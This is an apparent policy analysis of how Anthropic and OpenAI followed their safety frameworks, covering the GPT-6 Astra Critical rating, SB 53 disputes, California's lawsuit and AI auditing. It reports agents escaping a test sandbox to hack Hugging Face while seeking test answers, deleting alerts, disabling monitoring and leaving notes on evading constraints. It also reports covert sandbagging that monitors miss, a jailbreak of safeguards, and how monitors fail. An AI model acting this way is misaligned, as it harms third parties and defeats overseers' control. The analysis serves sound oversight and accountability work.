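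The main addition to the product was a set of classifiers that screened requests and answers in real time for a narrow range of weapons content, mostly biological. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples that a model generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Vetted users with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. To protect the weights, Anthropic required a second person's approval before staff could access them, and capped outbound traffic from the systems that held them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the cap as a way to prevent theft of the complete weights. Because the files are so large, the cap slows copying enough to give the security team time to notice. With invented figures, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need about 28 hours at a hundredth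 of that speed.

Anyone with an account could test the classifiers by sending a forbidden question. Nobody outside the company could test the cap.

Anthropic had also weakened its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. The amended policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written as news of the activation leaked, describes the core idea of such policies as holding back a risky model until its safeguards are sufficient. Such a policy constrains a firm only if the firm cannot redefine "sufficient" a week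 before launch. Anthropic had a respectable reason for the change, since stopping a trusted engineer is far harder than stopping an outsider, and claiming a protection it lacked would have been worse. But because the change came before the release, the claim that Opus 4 met ASL-3 implies less protection than a reader of the April policy would have assumed.

There is decent evidence that the policy prompted some of the safety work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started on the ASL-3 measures when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected that a later model might. A written standard with a foreseeable trigger gives engineers a target and a reason to ask for funding. The treatment of Sonnet 4 also suggests that the policy had an effect. A company acting on general caution might have put the new safeguards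 on both models, but Anthropic required them only for the one it could not show to be below the threshold. However, Sonnet 4 was also the less dangerous model, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, since sensible managers with no policy might have made the same choice.

Nothing public shows that Opus 4's release waited for the safeguards. Internal launch schedules would settle that.

### What OpenAI's framework required at the Critical level

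OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem in August 2026, because its Preparedness Framework specified what to do at the highest level, Critical, but not what would be enough. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

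If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework leaves undefined. The safeguards must cover development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this threshold.

It had not done so when Astra arrived. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in the unreleased model. Two other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and the company was already reworking its test environments. The dates below, from OpenAI's posts, help separate its responses to the two events.

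| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools; paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | The finding on Astra |
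| 18 August | Reported that many workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | The judgement of 1 September |

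OpenAI's framework required it to "halt" development until it had the right safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development.

OpenAI's conduct can be read as compliant, because the duty to halt ends once it has specified adequate safeguards, and it listed new controls in the same post that announced the finding. It also did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, when many of the controls were already running. But OpenAI listed these measures without setting out a Critical standard to judge them by, so an outsider cannot tell when the duty to halt ended, or whether it ever began. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an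 approach extending beyond the current framework and would revise the document. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating, still linked to the April 2025 version.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's most convincing tests used real software. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. They could supervise the model but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

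The benchmark scores deserve less weight. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. During those tests, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

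The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Set beside the definition, this is good evidence of a dangerous model and incomplete evidence of a Critical one. The definition speaks of many hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, while the outside tester reported failure on the most hardened targets. A company looking for grounds to stay at High could have found them. OpenAI chose the rating that brought more work and delay, which suggests that the written threshold carried some weight with whoever made the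 assessment. (A top danger rating is also an advertisement of sorts. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at that level.)

### What was in place at release

By 3 September OpenAI had added constraints of almost every kind. Training had made Astra refuse more often. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, with the other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. However, half came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. A fast classifier also flags conversations about weapons or hacking, and a slower model reads the flagged conversations and blocks the worst answers.

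Access limits make the largest measured difference. OpenAI reserves advanced hacking help for vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, which it opened to a small group first. When asked to write an attack demonstrating a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model everyone uses has the full ability, but safeguards, including OpenAI's vetting, keep most people from using it.

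Another system checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts. For some requests from other companies' software, it can send an alert but cannot stop the work. Similar monitoring inside OpenAI used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A firm that wrote its compliance documents for show would be unlikely to devote that much computing power to monitoring.

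OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to do badly on programming tasks and avoid detection, the first layer of the company's production monitor caught 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. A model that can fail a capability test unnoticed could stay below any threshold. OpenAI has not reported Astra hiding underperformance unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not complete its tests of the model as an agent and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

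Four private red-teaming firms attacked OpenAI's safeguards to look for weaknesses and found no way past them that met the company's criteria for a serious breach. OpenAI's own automated attacks did find breaches that serious, and the company says it added protections against them.

The decision rested on a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes that recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, using a Safeguards Report that the company publishes only in summary. Outsiders can try the refusals and apply for Daybreak Blue, but they cannot see the network isolation or the full report. OpenAI has published no Critical standard, so they would have nothing to compare the report with. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness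 team behind the framework in July, but the company denies this.

The framework's 2023 beta version would have set a stricter test. It let OpenAI release only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. The company abandoned those scores in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new version. Astra with its safeguards might have scored medium under the old rule, but nobody can check because OpenAI no longer gives such a score. OpenAI changed the text sixteen months before a model tested it, when the change had no immediate consequences and drew less attention than it would have in September.

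### Whether the threshold caused the delay

OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and 27 days passed between the first announcement and the launch. The framework was not the only cause of the delays. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI would have rebuilt its sandboxes after its models attacked another firm even if its policy had not required it.

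The scope of the new rules gives a better idea of what the threshold added. OpenAI required the new monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all tests in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools. Those models were rated only High, so the Critical threshold cannot explain that rule. On 7 August the company extended monitoring to every use of tools by Astra, including ordinary work by staff, and linked the extension to the finding. Two smaller models that OpenAI released later in September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were rated High and got the previous generation's safeguards. The safeguards therefore changed with the rating, as they had for Anthropic's two models in 2025, though again both could have followed the models' abilities.

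The most useful fact would be the launch date that OpenAI had planned on 5 August, followed by the Safety Advisory Group's records of what it asked for and what the leadership refused. OpenAI's framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor with access could read them. A model that reached Critical without a recent break-in would be a clearer case, because a break-in could also explain the caution.

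### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's original policy covered a worse case than either of these, in which a model needs safeguards that the company cannot provide. It promised to stop training or deploying such a model, whatever competitors did. Version 3 dropped that promise in February 2026. It also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting weights against the most capable states, from the first group to the second. The company still says that it would delay development if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken this commitment.

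Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. Its staff increasingly could not tell from tests whether a model had a dangerous ability. Governments had not produced the rules the company had hoped its example would encourage, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

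The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could equally have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise in small steps, with no single moment that causes alarm. In defending the revision as candid, GovAI answers the charge of bad faith but also concedes that the old document would not have caused a pause, which is what people had praised it for.

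In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but in February 2026 it used the same kind of uncertainty as part of its case for loosening the rule. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic knew how to build a classifier and cap outbound traffic, but not how to keep out a determined state attacker. Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI could meet its own requirement in under a month with isolation, monitoring and a lot of computing power. On this evidence, firms follow a threshold when they can satisfy it within weeks, and rewrite it when it might mean stopping indefinitely. The pattern rests on only three episodes at two companies, and it would fail if a firm withheld a finished model for a year because its framework required it.

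## Disputes over whether firms followed their frameworks

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and records apparent breaches, accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its framework requires once a model reaches a certain threshold. It said OpenAI had admitted that its model had reached that threshold. In September it accused the company of omitting risk ratings from its system cards. In November California sued OpenAI after its models attacked another company. No court has ruled on any of these disputes, and most of the established facts come from OpenAI's own publications.

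### The misalignment clause and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches several duties to a High rating for cybersecurity. The disputed duty requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for any "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm by itself, and are separate from those meant to stop harmful users. In an appendix that sets out the standard, OpenAI lists five arguments that can support a claim to meet it: the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, it has good values, it reliably follows instructions, people or programs watch it closely enough to stop any harm, or its restricted permissions leave it no means of doing harm.

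OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company had no definite evidence that the model was that capable, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

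OpenAI put extensive safeguards in place against misuse. It trained the model to refuse destructive requests, screened conversations in two stages, tracked risky accounts and required heavy users of the model's hacking abilities to verify their identity. But the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a message that got around the safeguards on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it expected to detect users who bypassed the safeguards.

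OpenAI had far fewer safeguards on use by its own staff. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only asynchronously, reviewing actions without delaying them. OpenAI wrote that this did not prevent harm to a degree "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it justifies its safeguards to its Safety Advisory Group. The monitoring also covered only use through standard software, so it may have missed employees who connected the model to tools in other ways.

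The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered the High threshold and broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said this misread the framework's clause on the safeguards, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had made the same concession in the system card several days before the report. The card said OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

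OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column next to the disputed clause. That column explains why High cyber capability is dangerous, and one reason it gives is that a model that also had long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The framework presents safeguards as responses to specific risks, and a model without long-range autonomy would not pose this one. The High rating for biological weapons also supports OpenAI's reading, because it mentions no such risk and requires no misalignment safeguards.

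But the cybersecurity clause contains no condition about autonomy, even though its drafters included one about large-scale internal deployment. A separate table in the framework covers long-range autonomy and proposes a misalignment report for an autonomous model with a High rating in any category. If the clause applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that table. In April 2025, ten months before the alleged violation, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also interpreted the clause as having no autonomy condition, though it qualified this with "probably". The Midas Project's reading is better, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

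The choice between the two readings matters less than either side suggests, because both depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have met the clause by showing that the model lacked this ability, while on OpenAI's reading the clause did not apply if the model lacked it. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It had no evidence that the model had the ability, but without a good test, that does little to show that the model lacked it. OpenAI had applied safeguards for hacking ability because it could not rule that ability out, but it withheld them for autonomy because it had not found the ability.

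The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI described improved long-horizon autonomy, but the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by the security company Irregular. In one of OpenAI's exercises, it found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake, used it to enter the simulated network's alarm system and deleted the alerts it had set off. The testers had told it to attack the network, so this was not misalignment, but it was close to the skill that worried the framework's drafters. OpenAI also wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from end to end. That ability overlaps heavily with long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could be unsure whether the model had this ability yet be willing to assume that it lacked long-range autonomy.

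By its own account, OpenAI released the model without internal monitoring that would have justified a Safeguards Report. Nobody has established that the model had long-range autonomy, or that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow a framework, so in court OpenAI's reading of the framework would have to be correct, not just sincere. In the system card, OpenAI promised to make the framework's meaning explicit in future versions. Seven months later, when it rated its Astra model Critical, it was still linking to the April 2025 text.

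The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The group looks for breaches, so its cases can't show how often firms keep their commitments. GPT-5.3-Codex fits the pattern, though OpenAI itself disclosed the problem on the day of release, and outsiders would have had much less evidence without that disclosure.

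### System cards without risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it has designated under SB 53, in May 2026. The framework covers four risks, including loss of control, and sets out three risk tiers. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has a section matching any of the four risks. OpenAI rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead.

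The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules but must then follow them. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the governance framework explained how its practices aligned with specific legal requirements. OpenAI did not say in its response whether it had ever assigned a tier to any of the models.

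Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the cards. It is less clear whether the omission breaks the law, because the governance framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the tiers. The omission also hides less than Forlini's article implies. The article reports that each tier brings different mitigations, but the framework attaches no set safeguards to any tier, so a reader who learned that Astra was in Tier 3 for cyberattacks would not know what OpenAI had to do about it.

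The Midas Project has a stronger argument about loss of control. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of catastrophic risk with each new model, and the summary must cover any assessment of whether the model could escape its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed that risk for Astra, it had to publish a summary of the assessment, and if it didn't assess the risk, it failed to do what the governance framework describes.

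OpenAI could reply that it published the summary under other headings. The Preparedness Framework does not rate loss of control, as the Midas Project points out, but it does list "undermining safeguards" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" as areas of research. OpenAI has also published tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring. A judge might well accept this as a summary of results. It would still be a poor summary, since readers would have to work out which test relates to which part of the framework.

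OpenAI could settle the charge quickly by publishing the tiers from the assessments it committed to recording. It has little financial reason to do so, because three maximum penalties would total $3 million, about 40 minutes of its revenue. OpenAI publishes no ratings under the document it designated for California, though it does publish them under another document that the state would find hard to enforce.

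### The attack on Hugging Face

In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default". In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

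The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, according to the state. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

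In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of state attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face detected the break-in independently and told the FBI, and that OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible. They also listed earlier warnings, quoting others' accounts that one agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and acknowledged in its 26 August report that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

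### What California alleges

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges its facts "based on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff has reason to believe but does not know first-hand. The state has not yet proved any of them. Some of the main allegations have much more support outside the complaint than others.

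Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its released models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and tests models. At least part of this is OpenAI's written policy. The Preparedness Framework calls for testing dangerous abilities on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a model that refuses a task would look less capable than it is. This is good practice, but it means the sandbox and monitoring must prevent harm that refusals would help prevent in a released product, so they need to be stronger in testing than anywhere else. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. If he can prove that, the missing refusals will matter mainly because they made a weak sandbox more dangerous.

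A second allegation is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. According to Bonta, the company gave assurances that it kept experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Constant oversight is hard to reconcile with OpenAI learning of a two-day attack from the victim. Much will depend on the exact wording of the assurances. In OpenAI's favor, it disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, five months before the attack, that its monitoring of internal use would not prevent harm. The disclosure weakens the claim that OpenAI hid the weakness, but it is also evidence that the company knew about it. Managers who reported weak accounting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act faced the same problem, since they could no longer claim ignorance.

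The allegation most relevant to compliance documents is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not name the policies. They could include the published frameworks, in which case a court may have its first chance to interpret one. They could also be engineering rules that no outsider has seen, and a breach of those would support the charge of carelessness without establishing that OpenAI had broken a public commitment.

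According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI also recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the same filing, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, at most about a third of the total. The larger figure calls for some caution because it was made public by OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit, and because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to an attack like the one in July. There is also no public count of test runs from which to calculate a rate.

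The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, saying the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This may explain why the complaint relies so heavily on what OpenAI has published. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

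### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller version of the statement. In it, OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It also says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Center for AI Safety says that OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that fell short of its new security rules.

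The point about other labs is partly right. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. This makes it fair to question the state's choice of whom to sue, and it suggests that every lab has difficulty containing such models. But it does little to answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told its own customers. A confident assurance about containment would look worse if every lab knew that containment was unreliable.

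As quoted, the statement neither disputes the figure of 80 nor defends the accuracy of the earlier assurances. Press statements rarely go into such detail, and a formal answer to the complaint may do both. The two sides contradict each other on cooperation, and the subpoenas and replies that would settle the matter are not public. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated that the company had "disregarded red flags".

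### Why the suit relies on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can compare what OpenAI told people with what it did, without having to show that a catastrophe was possible. The word "unlawful" in that law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The nuisance claim depends much less on documents. If the way OpenAI tests models endangers everyone with a computer on the internet, the company could be liable even if it had never published anything about safety. OpenAI will presumably answer that the July attack was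 a private injury because it harmed one company and a few of its customers.

The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total depends far more on how a court counts violations than on that rate. The state has sued two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted one violation per customer who received a misleading assurance, a million such customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

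The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance. The orders may matter most, because a judge who found a nuisance could require OpenAI to change its test environment, while SB 53 punishes a bad document or a broken promise with a fine. Such an order would impose a kind of legal duty about technical constraints that California's legislature had chosen not to write into law.

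### What SB 53 did not cover

OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The attack did not fit any of the act's four kinds of "critical safety incident."

| Kind of incident that firms must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to model weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported injury |
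| The firm loses control of a model, resulting in death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Nothing reported on this scale |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, showing materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

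The fourth category comes closest to applying. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests might not apply because the company was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. But the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than simply broken through a barrier while nobody was watching, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyer could reasonably advise that no report was due.

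The act's duty to publish did not help either, because these models were experimental and unreleased. That left only the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that OpenAI sends to the state.

The state could have argued that OpenAI broke its governance framework, most obviously the sandbox clause. Before July, outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI followed that clause. Even after a public failure, a breach is hard to prove. OpenAI promised to restrict outgoing connections by default, and it apparently did. According to OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI can have kept its promise even though the agents got past the restriction, because it did not promise that no model would reach an outside system without permission.

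In August, before the state sued, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wanted the law to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. By making the request, OpenAI conceded that the existing law left a gap where the attack happened, but it did not admit to doing anything unlawful.

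OpenAI may have had a self-interested motive, since it was already building this monitoring and would lose little if its competitors had to build it too, but that hardly affects the case for a legal requirement. Other firms' models had escaped as well, and a firm that tests more carefully than its rivals bears the delay alone unless the law binds them all. The wording of the law would matter more than the motive. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use in February, but by its own account that monitoring could not prevent harm because it did not hold up the model's actions. A statute that required only "monitoring" would allow that arrangement. To stop an attack like the one in July, the statute would have to require a monitor that can halt an agent before it reaches someone else's computer.

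## What independent auditors would need to check

Even if a statute required a monitor that can halt an agent in time, someone outside the firm would have to confirm that the monitor existed, was kept running and worked. METR did something similar after the Hugging Face attack, in what *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes as the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. A week after OpenAI announced the incident, METR had published its own outline of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need.

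### What an outsider adds

Readers of a firm's own statement have to trust its honesty and competence. An auditor can replace some of that trust with evidence, but how much depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor can confirm that a procedure exists by reading the policy and the software, and that staff followed it by checking records. To find out whether the procedure works, someone has to trigger the event it is meant to stop. Illinois's audits will probably go no further than the records, and a firm that presented passing one as proof that its safeguards work would be audit-washing.

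*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify a firm's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The evaluation against outside standards matters because a firm that claims very little can easily prove its claims. The paper also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only released products would have had no reason to look at the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

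### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the auditor relies on the firm | Feasibility and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | The peak of current practice; a baseline for all frontier developers |
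| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more non-public information | Less | A near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with methods that withstand deception | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

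An AAL-1 pass means roughly that a system behaved well in the auditor's tests, assuming the firm told the truth about it. The firm might, for instance, have given the auditor a different version of the model from the one it runs. AAL-2 makes such deception harder, because the auditor sees more records and can compare them.

The recommendations are based mainly on what auditors can do now and how much is at stake. Evaluators already work at AAL-1, so a government could require it without waiting for new methods. The leading developers have the most capable unreleased models, and auditors can learn little about how a company handles those models from auditing a single system. METR's six days at OpenAI seem to qualify as AAL-1 at best.

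An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a firm changes its software, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They do not tie a level to one visit of a set length. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and run automatic checks on settings that change daily. The annual audit in Illinois covers only the periodic review. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, so parts of an annual report on the company could be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

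Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to ask someone else whether AAL-2 is worth its cost, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### Why questioning a model from outside falls short

An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model prompts and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. The auditor can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the answers don't reveal why the model gave them. The auditor may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

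"White-box" access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal calculations. They can then search mathematically for inputs that cause harmful answers, or retrain a copy to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the firm's internal test results. This access is probably the most useful for auditing framework clauses, since most of them concern what a firm does.

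The experiments that Goyal and colleagues review mostly support the argument. In one, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. But in another study, lie detectors that used a model's internal activity did only slightly better than ones that used its text.

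### How much access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much an auditor gains from each additional resource. They treat an audit as a prediction problem, in which the auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to predict some fact about a model. Three quantities limit the probe:

- Access, ℓ, is how far into the model the auditor can see. At ℓ = 0 the auditor sees only the output. At ℓ = 1 the auditor also gets the numerical scores or word probabilities behind it. Each further step adds a hidden layer, one of the stages of calculation between input and output, starting near the output.
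- Data, n, is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute, p, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score from repeatedly training probes for each combination of ℓ, n and p. Combinations with equal scores form a level curve. If an auditor can move along the curve by giving up access and adding queries, the two resources are fungible, and the curve shows how many extra queries make up for a given loss of access.

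The rate varied widely across the three tasks. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, much as New York's hiring audits do. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate it from those alone.

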